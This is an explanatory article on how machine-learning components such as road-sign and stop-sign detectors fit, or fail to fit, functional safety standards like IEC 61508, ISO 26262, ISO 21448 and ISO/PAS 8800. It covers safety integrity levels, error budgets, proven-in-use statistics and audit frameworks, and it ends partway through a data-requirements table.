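# Machine learning components in classical safety engineering and its standards

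## What do the classical safety standards require, and why does machine learning not fit them?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly and failing in a safe way. In a chemical plant, for example, a pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve must together shut down a reactor before it bursts. On a railway, signalling equipment must keep two trains off the same stretch of track. Most of the standards that engineers in these fields follow derive from IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and European railways have their own standards, EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129. All of them assume hardware that wears out and software that people write line by line. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training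 on data and fits neither assumption.

Software was once hard to fit into safety engineering too. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) recounts that plants built their safety logic from electromechanical relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists objected that software was opaque and hard to verify, and that a fault could stay hidden for a long time. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to use these controllers anyway, and it sets requirements for how people specify, build and check them.

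### From hazard to assessment

IEC 61508 arranges this work in a safety lifecycle of 16 phases. It starts with the equipment, such as a reactor vessel. In a structured review, engineers assess what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. They then compare the resulting risk with the risk that the company or the regulator accepts. The safety functions must reduce the risk to that accepted level.

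Suppose the pressure leaves its safe range once every two years, and the company tolerates at most one burst every 400 years. The shutdown function may then fail at most once in 200 demands, a probability of 0.005. That puts it in the second of four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously and set how strictly its makers must develop it. The limit is per demand for functions that face a demand less than once a year, and per hour for those that work more often or continuously.

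| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At its strictest, SIL 4 allows one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about one in 114,000 years. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that on the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking that keeps trains apart is rated SIL 4 and the door control is rated SIL 3.

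The engineers next write a safety requirements specification, which states what each function must do and at which level. The software work then follows a path that textbooks draw as a V. The left side runs from requirements to an architecture, then modules, then code. The right side runs from tests of single modules to tests of modules together and then of the whole system, and each test refers back to a document on the left. Lundteigen's example traces the requirement that the software shut down the reactor at high pressure to one named pressure transmitter on one input channel and one named valve on one output channel, and anyone can follow the links in both directions.

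Before start-up, people from outside the project, often from another company, carry out a functional safety assessment. They read selected documents and question the engineers on whether the methods suit the task and whether anything is missing. After start-up, the operators record failures and use them to recalculate the failure rates, and any modification goes back to the lifecycle phase it affects.

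A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how this argument leads under ISO 26262 from hazards through safety goals and requirements to verification and test results, so that a reader can trace the finished software back to the hazards it guards against.

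Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the situation arises, E1 to E4) and controllability by the people involved (C0 to C3). Only the worst score on all three gives the highest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D. Each step down on any score lowers the result by one grade, through C, B and A to "quality management" (QM), where the standard adds no safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an airbag that fires unprompted as an example of ASIL D and failed brake lights as an example of ASIL B.

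### Why software gets methods and hardware gets a rate

As hardware ages, contacts corrode and valves stick, and a manufacturer who observes enough of them can state how many fail per million hours. These are random hardware failures, and engineers use their rates to calculate whether a function falls within its band.

Software does not wear out, but it can fail because of a mistake in specification, design or code. Such a failure is called systematic, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. For example, if a programmer writes "greater than" in a pressure check where the requirement had "greater than or equal to", every copy of the program fails whenever the pressure exactly equals the limit, until someone corrects the code. A failure rate would only measure how often those conditions occur, and the engineers do not know what the conditions are, because if they did, they would have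 fixed the mistake.

IEC 61508 controls systematic failures through prescribed methods. Its tables list techniques and rate each one for each SIL, from mandatory down to "not recommended". For instance, a language with strict data types is highly recommended at every level, while automatic checking of error-prone parts of the language is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4. ISO 26262 has similar tables for the ASILs. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the principle behind these tables is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Nobody has to measure the error rate. The link between rigour and safety is an assumption based on long experience with ordinary programs.

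### A speed limiter and a road-sign network

When a programmer writes a speed limiter for a van, most of the requirement fits in one sentence: the limiter must cut the drive torque within half a second when the measured speed exceeds the set limit. A reviewer can read the code in a few minutes. Testers try speeds just below, at and just above the limit, then a dead speed sensor, and a tool confirms that the tests have exercised every branch of the code. If a test fails, the programmer can correct the line responsible.

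Suppose the van now gets its speed limit from a camera, using a neural network that classifies road signs. The law defines what the printed sign looks like, but no engineer can specify which arrays of pixels show one, given snow, glare, bent posts, and speed stickers on the backs of lorries. Salay and Czarnecki describe the same difficulty with pedestrians. A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair. It also relies on terms like "leg", which is no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

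A complete specification allows only one output for each legal input, while a partial one only narrows the choice. An invariant is a useful kind of partial specification. It requires a network *F* to give the same output when an image *I* undergoes a change *g* that should not matter, such as a shift of one pixel, so *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*. Invariants can expose errors, but they do not determine the correct output.

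Training examples cannot replace the missing specification, because a training set contains only some of the potentially infinite set of inputs that a specification covers. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, find that engineers can still state the top-level requirement in full ("identify pedestrians"), specify what the data must contain, and check the data against that specification. But they cannot trace these requirements to what the trained network does, and a classical safety case needs that link too.

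Engineers cannot review a neural network's design by reading it, because its behaviour is encoded in a large number of numerical weights. The International Organization for Standardization and the IEC addressed this problem in a joint technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report explains that in ordinary safety software, engineers give each risk its own countermeasure and test each countermeasure separately. In a network, the countermeasure may be a batch of extra training images. Nobody can isolate the effect of those images, and they may weaken an earlier countermeasure. Retraining on the same data can also produce a structurally different network, as Salay and colleagues note, which makes it hard to reuse an old assessment.

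Code coverage also fails as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program that runs a network is short and performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one test image can execute almost all of it. A coverage tool would then report close to full coverage, but the testers would have learned nothing about how the network handles a second image. Coverage is informative for hand-written software only because the structure of the code corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem.

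Developers can build a correct limiter, but they expect a trained network to be wrong some of the time, and they can only estimate how often from samples. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, compare the usual model accuracy of 80 to 99 per cent with the hourly failure limits for railway functions and conclude that it falls short. The gap is real, but the two figures have different units. At one image a second, 99 per cent accuracy means 36 wrong answers an hour, while SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. But a sign stays in view for many images, and many wrong answers endanger nobody. To convert accuracy into an hourly rate of dangerous failures, engineers need to know how errors cluster from image to image and which of them matter on the road, neither of which an accuracy score measures.

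Such an error fits neither class of failure well. The same image produces the same wrong answer each time, as with a systematic failure, but there is no single mistake to find and correct. In practice, engineers can describe the errors only by their frequency. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore propose counting them against the allowance for random failures.

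A frequency measured on a sample holds only while future conditions resemble those in the sample. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, conclude that every copy of a trained system must work in an environment similar to the one that supplied its data. Small changes can break this condition. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions a change of season and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. The limiter's comparison of two numbers, by contrast, stays correct in any weather, provided the speed sensor works. Dangerous situations are also rare, so even a representative data set may contain very few of them.

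### What the standards said about AI

The software architecture table (A.2) in Part 3 of IEC 61508's 2010 edition lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and rates it "not recommended" for SIL 2 to 4. This rating is strong advice against using a technique, and anyone who uses the technique anyway should justify the choice.

Braband and Schäbe doubt that this entry covers a neural network that performs the control task. Part 7 of the standard explains the entry in terms of AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance, and the neighbouring entry, "dynamic reconfiguration", has the same rating. They infer that the committee wanted to exclude systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault and so become unpredictable. A network that recognises signs from the start is a feature of the system rather than a reaction to a fault.

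The wording supports them, but their reading permits less use of AI than it seems to. Lundteigen argues that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all, because Part 3 also requires software to have a correct specification, be free from intrinsic design faults, be simple, and behave predictably. Each of these requirements is hard for a learned component to meet, whatever table A.2 was meant for. In *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, a whitepaper co-published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) call the standard "not fully applicable" to AI systems. The railway software standard EN 50716 also has an entry for AI and machine learning. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* outlines a working group's planned amendment to clarify that this entry mainly concerns the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support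 tools.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that the AI entry in IEC 61508 is under review. Its annex goes through the software methods in Part 3 of IEC 61508 one at a time and judges many of them applicable. It finds that coding standards and strict data types suit the libraries that run a network but are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself. Some of the favourable judgements seem generous. For example, the annex lists tracing from software requirements to architecture as applicable without comment, although the main text explains that training data contain no individual statements to trace.

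In 2017, Salay and colleagues did a similar analysis for cars, using the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262 Part 6, which covers software. They counted 75 techniques, 34 of them for single software units, and sorted those 34 by whether they work for a learned component. Tests that don't depend on a unit's internals, such as trying values at the edge of a range, apply unchanged. Code walk-throughs would need adapting. About 40 per cent of the 34 do not apply at all. One example is the rule against using one variable name for two purposes, because a neural network has no variable names in that sense. Many of the highly recommended techniques that apply directly are for the lower ASILs, where the risk is lowest.

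A year later, Salay and Czarnecki, now counting 83 methods, asked which of the two obstacles was more serious. They gave each recommended method one point and each highly recommended method two, then calculated what share of the points belonged to methods that could still be used.

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable model | 50% | 52% |
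| A specification, but an unreadable model | 26% | 97% |

A perception network usually has neither a full specification nor a readable model, and they did not score that combination. Its score can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods, by weight, still apply. They advised using machine learning only where programming will not work. Engineers can, for example, specify and program the task "detect obstacles within 10 metres" with radar or laser sensors, and because every pedestrian is an obstacle, this can sometimes replace pedestrian detection.

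### Hazards with nothing broken

These requirements all concern faults. But at dusk, with low sun behind a speed sign and wet snow over half of it, the van's network could fail to detect the sign, and the van would keep to the old, higher limit. This could happen even if the camera and processor worked as designed and the software had no bug. No part would have malfunctioned, so the event would fall outside ISO 26262.

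ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers such events under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Engineers who follow it look for functional insufficiencies, which are limits of specification or performance that can lead to a hazard under certain conditions. They also look for the conditions that trigger these insufficiencies within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which the system is intended. The standard divides driving scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and not hazardous. The snowed-over sign is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone thinks of it or encounters it in a test drive. Engineers can then add a map as a second source for the speed limit or restrict where the function works. They aim to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk meets a criterion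 set beforehand, for example that the system be no more dangerous than a competent human driver. Because nobody can list the unknown scenarios, evidence about them has to come from statistics on simulated and real driving.

The two car standards can lead to different conclusions about the same function. Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chip maker Qualcomm, analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Its perception software may wrongly judge a road suitable. Because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle, their ISO 26262 analysis rated this error QM, with no ASIL. A team that stopped there would have left the network out of its safety work. The SOTIF analysis found that the same error could cause severe injury and that drivers might not always be able to control the vehicle, so the engineers must evaluate the remaining risk.

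ISO 21448 allows for imperfect functions, which ISO 26262 had no way to represent. Salay and Czarnecki examined a draft of ISO 21448 in 2018 and found that it addressed performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests, but had no counterpart to the software development requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. The 2022 edition added an annex on machine learning, but detailed requirements for developing the learned component itself came only with ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024.

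## What did the 2021 whitepaper and its authors propose?

On 6 October 2020, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the association of the TÜV inspection companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute held a workshop on auditing AI systems. The whitepaper *Towards Auditable AI Systems* followed in May 2021. Its 22 authors include Heidy Khlaaf, then of the London safety consultancy Adelard, and Hendrik Schäbe of TÜV Rheinland, who had written about the safety assessment of AI with Jens Braband the year before. The individual sections don't name their authors. Berghoff and colleagues wanted to contribute to the EU's debate about regulating AI at a time when auditors had no accepted criteria or tools for neural networks.

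The whitepaper has a short part on safety, but most of it concerns security threats, such as stickers that make a network misread a road sign or training data that an attacker has altered.

### A life cycle within a life cycle

Berghoff and colleagues divide the life of a neural network into planning, data, training, evaluation and operation, with developers going back and forth between these phases. They place this cycle inside the functional safety lifecycle, which adds a long analysis before it and decommissioning after it. For the van that reads speed signs, engineers would work out what happens when the van keeps to a wrong limit, and set a SIL or ASIL, before anyone collected images. The analysis may also show that the task is too dangerous for AI, or that errors have no critical consequences and the network needs no SIL.

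This analysis works as well for a network as for any other controller. Braband and Schäbe point out that engineers who determine a SIL treat the control system as a black box and look only at what its failures would cause.

The difficulties come later, because IEC 61508 does not cover the inner cycle. For instance, some networks keep learning during operation, and Berghoff and colleagues leave open when and how often to re-evaluate them. Every modification requires new checks, so a network that learned continuously would need continuous reassessment.

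### Arguments in place of prescribed methods

Because the methods prescribed by IEC 61508 do not fully apply, Berghoff and colleagues use a form of safety case called claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Evidence can come from tests, formal proofs, the development process or earlier experience. Engineers may choose whatever evidence suits the claim, which helps when no standard lists the right methods.

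Suppose the claim is that the van's network reads signs reliably in rain, and the evidence is its accuracy on 5,000 rainy images. The claim then also needs an argument that these images resemble the rain the van will drive in. Berghoff and colleagues recommend that assessors also make counterclaims, an idea they take partly from the Assurance 2.0 method. An assessor might object that all 5,000 images came from one camera in one summer. Later writers call such an objection a defeater. People who look only for supporting evidence tend to find it, and having to ask repeatedly why the system might be unsafe works against this bias.

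The obvious alternative was to write new tables prescribing measures for a particular kind of AI at each SIL. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, sketches such tables but notes that safety standards define no metrics for how effective a measure is. For ordinary software, long experience makes up for this. Nobody had comparable experience with neural networks, so a committee would have had little basis for deciding which measures belonged at SIL 3.

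An argument's structure does not establish how much evidence is enough. Braband and Schäbe had already criticized the draft of UL 4600, an American standard that requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles, for this weakness. They thought the draft covered what to argue but not how to argue it.

### A proof about one image

Formal proof would be the strongest evidence, and researchers can prove one property, pointwise robustness, for some networks. A network *F* is pointwise robust at an image *x*₀ if *F*(*x*) = *F*(*x*₀) for every image *x* within a small distance ε of *x*₀. For example, the network gives the same answer for a photo of a 30 km/h sign after any change that alters each pixel by at most one per cent.

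There are far too many such images to test one by one, so one technique, abstract interpretation, represents them all as a geometric shape and computes what each layer of the network does to that shape. If every point in the final shape corresponds to the answer "30", the proof succeeds. The shapes are approximations that cover more than the real images, so a proof can fail even when the network is robust. In 2021, complete guarantees of this kind worked only for small and medium-sized networks.

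Even a successful proof covers only the neighbourhood of one photo. If the van takes another photo a metre closer to the sign, the edges move and many pixels change by far more than one per cent, so the proof no longer applies. Engineers could repeat the proof for every image in their test set, but the next image from the road would almost certainly lie outside all these neighbourhoods. To show that the system is robust, they would have to prove robustness around every future input, which Berghoff and colleagues consider infeasible in most practical applications. The proof also shows only that the network's answer stays the same, so if the network misclassifies the original photo, it misclassifies the neighbouring ones too.

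They conclude that formal verification cannot yet carry a full audit.

### Easier tasks and better tools

The whitepaper ends by proposing to combine two strategies. The first is to create favourable conditions: define the task narrowly, keep the model simple, give auditors access to the model and its data, and do without AI where the risk analysis requires it. The second is to invest in research, for instance on metrics, realistic synthetic data, detectors that reject suspicious inputs, and redundant systems that work in different ways. The whitepaper proposes starting with selected use cases, whose lessons would go into a modular toolbox, then into technical guidelines and finally into standards.

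A lane-keeping system presented at the next workshop, in October 2021, shows how far simplification can go. In their follow-up whitepaper of 2022, Berghoff and colleagues describe a control network that steers a car with only 19 artificial neurons, and whose developers could identify the role of every neuron. However, the system still relied on an ordinary convolutional network to perceive the road, a task nobody can specify, and to reduce the camera image to the 32 values that the control network takes as input.

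The Federal Office also tried an audit on a network that classifies German traffic signs. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) describes how the project drew up 50 requirements and applied some of them to the network, whose standard accuracy was above 99 per cent. One requirement limited the worst-case error, and the auditors set the pass mark at 90 per cent accuracy. The network failed in heavy rain, where it classified 2,031 of 2,580 images correctly (79 per cent), and under an attack that alters the pixels step by step to increase the error, where it classified 552 correctly (21 per cent). It passed a check that its decisions depended on the sign itself, and it met the requirement for independent training and test data because the source code divided the images into three separate sets.

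The audit found weaknesses that the standard accuracy score did not reveal. But von Twickel does not derive the 90 per cent from a hazard analysis, so even a pass would not have shown that the network met any particular SIL.

### Charging errors to the failure budget

In a 2020 paper that the whitepaper cites as a first approach to the problem, Braband and Schäbe work out how to count a network's errors against the allowance for random hardware failures. This leaves a smaller allowance for the hardware itself.

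They demonstrate the idea on a classifier that labels an object "left" if a single measured value *X* is at most a threshold *z*, and "right" otherwise. If "left" means that a level crossing is blocked and "right" means that it is clear, reporting a blocked crossing as clear is dangerous, while reporting a clear one as blocked only delays a train.

The values for blocked crossings follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ. The probability of a dangerous error is then

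α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/σ),

where Φ(*k*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *k* standard deviations above the mean. SIL 1 allows up to 0.1 failures per demand. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI. If the engineers knew *m* and σ exactly and wanted α = 0.025, they would put the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean.

In practice they have to estimate both from a sample, and the sample may mislead them. They therefore replace each estimate with a pessimistic bound that is wrong with probability γ. If both bounds hold, the error probability is at most α. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most 2γ, and for that case the calculation assumes that the system always errs. This gives the budget

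0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

For a sample of 100 blocked crossings, the upper bound for the mean lies 0.23 estimated standard deviations above the sample mean. (Braband and Schäbe's printed formula subtracts this margin, but they rightly call for an upper bound in the text.) The upper bound for the standard deviation is 1.19 times the estimate. The threshold must then lie 0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19 = 2.56 estimated standard deviations above the sample mean. With limited data, the engineers must set a higher threshold and therefore report more clear crossings as blocked.

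Braband and Schäbe leave the calculation for SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, to the reader. The table splits that limit in the same proportions. The last two rows assume that the values for clear crossings have the same spread and a mean four standard deviations higher.

| | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per demand | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Share for the AI | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| α | 0.025 | 0.000025 |
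| γ | 0.0125 | 0.0000125 |
| Threshold if *m* and σ are known | 1.96 | 4.06 |
| Threshold with a sample of 100 | 2.56 | 6.1 |
| Clear crossings reported as blocked, *m* and σ known | 2% | 52% |
| Clear crossings reported as blocked, sample of 100 | 7% | 98% |

At SIL 4 the classifier would stop nearly every train. A sample of 10,000 would lower the threshold from 6.1 to about 4.2, but no amount of data can bring it below 4.06. The railway would need a sensor that separates the two cases more clearly.

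The two parts of the budget also behave differently in use. If the sample is unrepresentative, the engineers' estimate is wrong for every copy of the system at once. So 2γ is the chance that the whole fleet is worse than promised, not the chance of separate failures scattered over many demands. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that their reading of γ is Bayesian and needs a suitable prior, meaning an assumption about *m* and σ made before seeing the data.

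### When the model is wrong

All of this assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic for this reason and warn against taking the assumption for granted.

How much it matters if the values are not normally distributed depends on the SIL. Suppose the engineers know the mean and standard deviation exactly, but the values follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal one but has slightly heavier tails. At the SIL 1 threshold, the probability of a dangerous error rises from 0.025 to 0.028, which hardly matters. At the SIL 4 threshold, it rises from 0.000025 to about 0.00064, some 25 times the allowance and six times the limit for the whole system. The engineers would get little warning from a sample of 100, which has only about a 6 per cent chance of containing even one value that far out.

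For a camera image, *X* is thousands of pixel values instead of one number, and nobody knows their distribution. Braband and Schäbe respond that an assessor must examine the model itself, that the developer must disclose it, and that simpler types of model make this easier. They also cite a theorem that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. A network can therefore represent the right boundary between two classes, provided the boundary is continuous. An assessor needs to know whether training finds the right weights, which the theorem does not show.

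### Hours without failure

If nobody can analyse the model, its service record might be used as evidence instead. Engineers call software "proven in use" when it has run long enough without failing. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). To exclude a rate of λ or higher with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, so *T* must be at least (ln 20)/λ, or about 3/λ. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

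The rule requires 300,000 hours for SIL 1, which has an hourly limit of 10⁻⁵, and 300 million hours for SIL 4, which has a limit of 10⁻⁸. Braband and Schäbe's 2020 paper also gives 300 million hours for SIL 4, but its figure for SIL 1 is 3 million, which is ten times too high. The two limits differ by a factor of 1,000, while the paper's hours differ only by a factor of 100. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 offers guidance on such claims for existing software, and Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set out to replace it with something more helpful in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Their table gives the same hours as the rule for both limits.

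A million cars that each drive an hour a day would accumulate three hundred million hours in ten months, so a large fleet could reach that number, but the conditions are harder to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood require that the operators detect every failure and that the distribution of future inputs be "identical" to that of past ones. In one of their examples, a rare combination of inputs switches a program into maintenance mode, where it no longer does its job. If this combination never occurred in the recorded history but sometimes occurs in the new application, the record cannot be used to predict the program's reliability there.

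Both conditions would be hard to meet for a sign-reading network. If it misses a sign and nothing happens, usually nobody records the failure, and roads and weather never repeat exactly. Retraining also resets the count of hours to zero.

### A challenge and two ways out

Braband and Schäbe propose that researchers first solve a small problem, in which each point on a plane belongs to one of two classes. Nobody knows what process generated the points, although the engineers have some control over how many they get. The classification must meet a given safety integrity level (SIL), and any method is allowed, including a neural network. Braband and Schäbe ask what assumptions would support a safety argument that meets a standard such as IEC 61508, and how anyone could check those assumptions in practice. They argue that if even this problem has no answer, at least some kinds of AI have no place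 in safety functions.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by ignoring the process behind the points and testing the finished classifier on fresh examples of the dangerous class. If it makes no errors in *n* independent tests, elementary statistics gives an upper bound on its error probability, whatever the distribution. If the AI's share of the budget is split equally between the error probability and the chance that the bound is wrong, SIL 1 requires 146 such tests and SIL 4 about 424,000. This method requires a large amount of labelled data instead of an assumption about the distribution's shape. Engineers must still justify the other assumption, that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet.

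Until someone meets the challenge, Braband and Schäbe see two ways to use AI without an extensive safety assessment of the model. In the first, the AI has no safety role, and a risk analysis confirms that its errors cannot cause serious harm. In the second, a simpler conventional system with the required SIL checks every dangerous decision and can block it. For example, a network may steer a warehouse robot while a laser scanner and a few lines of code stop the motors whenever anything comes within a metre.

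The checker works here because "something is within a metre" is easy to specify and measure. A checker would not help much with the misread speed sign, because it would need another source for the correct limit, such as a map, to detect the error. If the image is the only evidence available, the checker has to solve the same perception problem as the network.

### The Certification Readiness Matrix

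In their 2022 whitepaper, Berghoff and colleagues proposed the Certification Readiness Matrix to track how much of an AI system auditors can audit. The matrix has a row for each phase of the AI life cycle and for the system's surroundings, such as the organisation that runs it. Its seven columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell gets a score from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (a full audit is possible).

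They used the ten talks at the 2021 workshop to fill in an example. Traceability, risk management and parts of performance scored highest, because auditors can largely adapt methods they already have. Most of the remaining work was in security, safety, robustness and interpretability, where the authors thought breakthroughs were unlikely in the near future.

The ranking is plausible, but the scores mean little. The authors had no scoring rules and say they derived the scores "by intuition". For each cell they took the highest score from any of the ten talks, which covered subjects as different as skin cancer detection, biometrics and driving. The matrix therefore combines the best results from different applications, and possibly no single system could match it. Readers cannot check this because the authors did not publish the scores for individual talks.

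Berghoff and colleagues planned to develop a full set of scoring rules within a year. In June 2023, von Twickel still presented the 2022 matrix without rules, and reported that audit methods and tools either did not exist or were not yet practical enough. The rules do not seem to have appeared since. The Federal Office for Information Security's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists only the 2021 and 2022 whitepapers from the series. The office has started on a broader framework. The security consultancy usd AG reports in *A5* (2026) that the office published a draft called the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture in July 2026 and invited comments until the end of August.

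## How does ISO/PAS 8800 bring a learned component into car safety engineering?

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among member countries than a full standard. It applies to AI that performs a function in a car and to AI that acts as a safety mechanism. The specification focuses mainly on machine learning, according to ISO, but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

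### The division of labour

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two existing car standards, each of which still covers a different kind of problem. Engineers follow ISO 26262, with changes for AI, to address malfunctions, such as a damaged memory chip that alters a network's weights or a programming mistake in the library that runs the network. They follow ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies, such as the missed snow-covered sign, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends that standard with a model of what causes these insufficiencies.

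The specification also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO 21448 concerns functions that depend on awareness of the vehicle's surroundings.

Hazard analysis stays with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who pass the resulting safety requirements down to the AI team.

At this point ISO 26262 would offer tables of methods. ISO/PAS 8800 instead requires each project to build its own assurance argument, which is the specification's name for the part of the safety case about AI. Berghoff and colleagues had recommended this approach in 2021. ISO's reason is that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for any set of detailed requirements to make the remaining risk acceptable in every case.

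### From requirements to retraining

Richard Hawkins of the University of York sits on the British committee that follows this work. His *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (British Standards Institution, 2025) lists the main requirements for most phases of the lifecycle.

The AI team first defines the input space, which is everything the network must handle, from weather and sign types to image resolution. Each AI safety requirement must trace to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. If the network meets its requirements in only part of the input space, such as in light fog, the team must report this to the vehicle engineers, who can then restrict the operational design domain.

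In the design phase, the team justifies its choice of AI technology. It also chooses architectural measures, such as a second sensor channel, and development measures, such as a different training method. It then argues that the combination works. The team must check whether differences between the development computers and the vehicle's computer could affect safety.

A month before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, criticized the car industry's standards for lagging behind general AI standards on data and lifecycles. ISO/PAS 8800 gives data sets their own lifecycle, with a safety analysis, requirements, verification, validation and maintenance. Data requirements must trace to the AI safety requirements, so an assessor can follow a hazard down to, say, a requirement for training images in heavy rain. But only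 testing can show whether the network learned the right thing from those images, so the gap that Salay and colleagues found in 2017 remains.

For verification, testers use the methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262 that do not require readable code. They test the AI component alone, then the integrated AI system, and then confirm in the vehicle that the original safety requirements hold. In the safety analysis, engineers use the test results to look for causes of errors, and their findings can lead to new data, a new design or new requirements.

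Once the vehicle is on the road, the manufacturer collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument. A retrained network needs new validation and approval before release.

Most of these requirements are about what a team must produce and justify. None of the ones Hawkins lists sets a minimum accuracy or amount of data. For example, every test needs a pass mark, but the team chooses it.

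### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts many ideas from ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety in all industries. The report classifies AI by what it does and by how well engineers can assure it. The usage level describes what it does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically |
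| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the system, with or without automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Separated from the safety function so that it cannot affect it |

The technology class describes how well existing methods cover a technology. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that, together with the standards, are sufficient. Nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for class III. The van's sign-reading network is class II at best.

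The boundary between classes II and III is hard to apply because engineers need to know that the available methods are sufficient before they can place a network in class II, and the safety case is supposed to establish that.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not use these labels in its own requirements. It applies whenever engineers can foresee assigning a safety requirement to the AI, which corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C. ISO considers ISO 26262 alone sufficient for some class I technology.

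### A stop-sign detector

Hawkins's example is a network that detects traffic signs for a self-driving vehicle on British roads. Software first adjusts each camera image and can reject one that is too dark or noisy. The network then draws a box around each sign and labels its type. A database combines these results with other sensor data, and a decision component uses the database to control the vehicle.

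The vehicle engineers begin with the number of missed stop signs they can accept per 1,000 miles. From the number of stop signs on those miles, they calculate the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. They then use the camera's frame rate, the rule for deciding when to brake and the braking distance to work out how well the network must perform on single frames. Hawkins gives no figures for these steps, but the results are three requirements:

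- The network must detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95 per cent of frames in which one is within 80 metres on the vehicle's path.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none in more than 99 per cent of frames. (Hawkins's wording is ambiguous, but this is evidently the meaning.)
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins translates all three into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the network finds. If the network reports only its highest-confidence detections, precision is usually high and recall low. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the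 network reports more signs. Mean average precision is the average of these areas across the types of sign.

The network must keep this score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

### German images for British roads

The data came from Germany: about 52,000 camera images with 43 classes of traffic sign. Hawkins checks them against five requirements.

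| Requirement | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | Accepted a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on British roads | Removed signs that Britain does not use |
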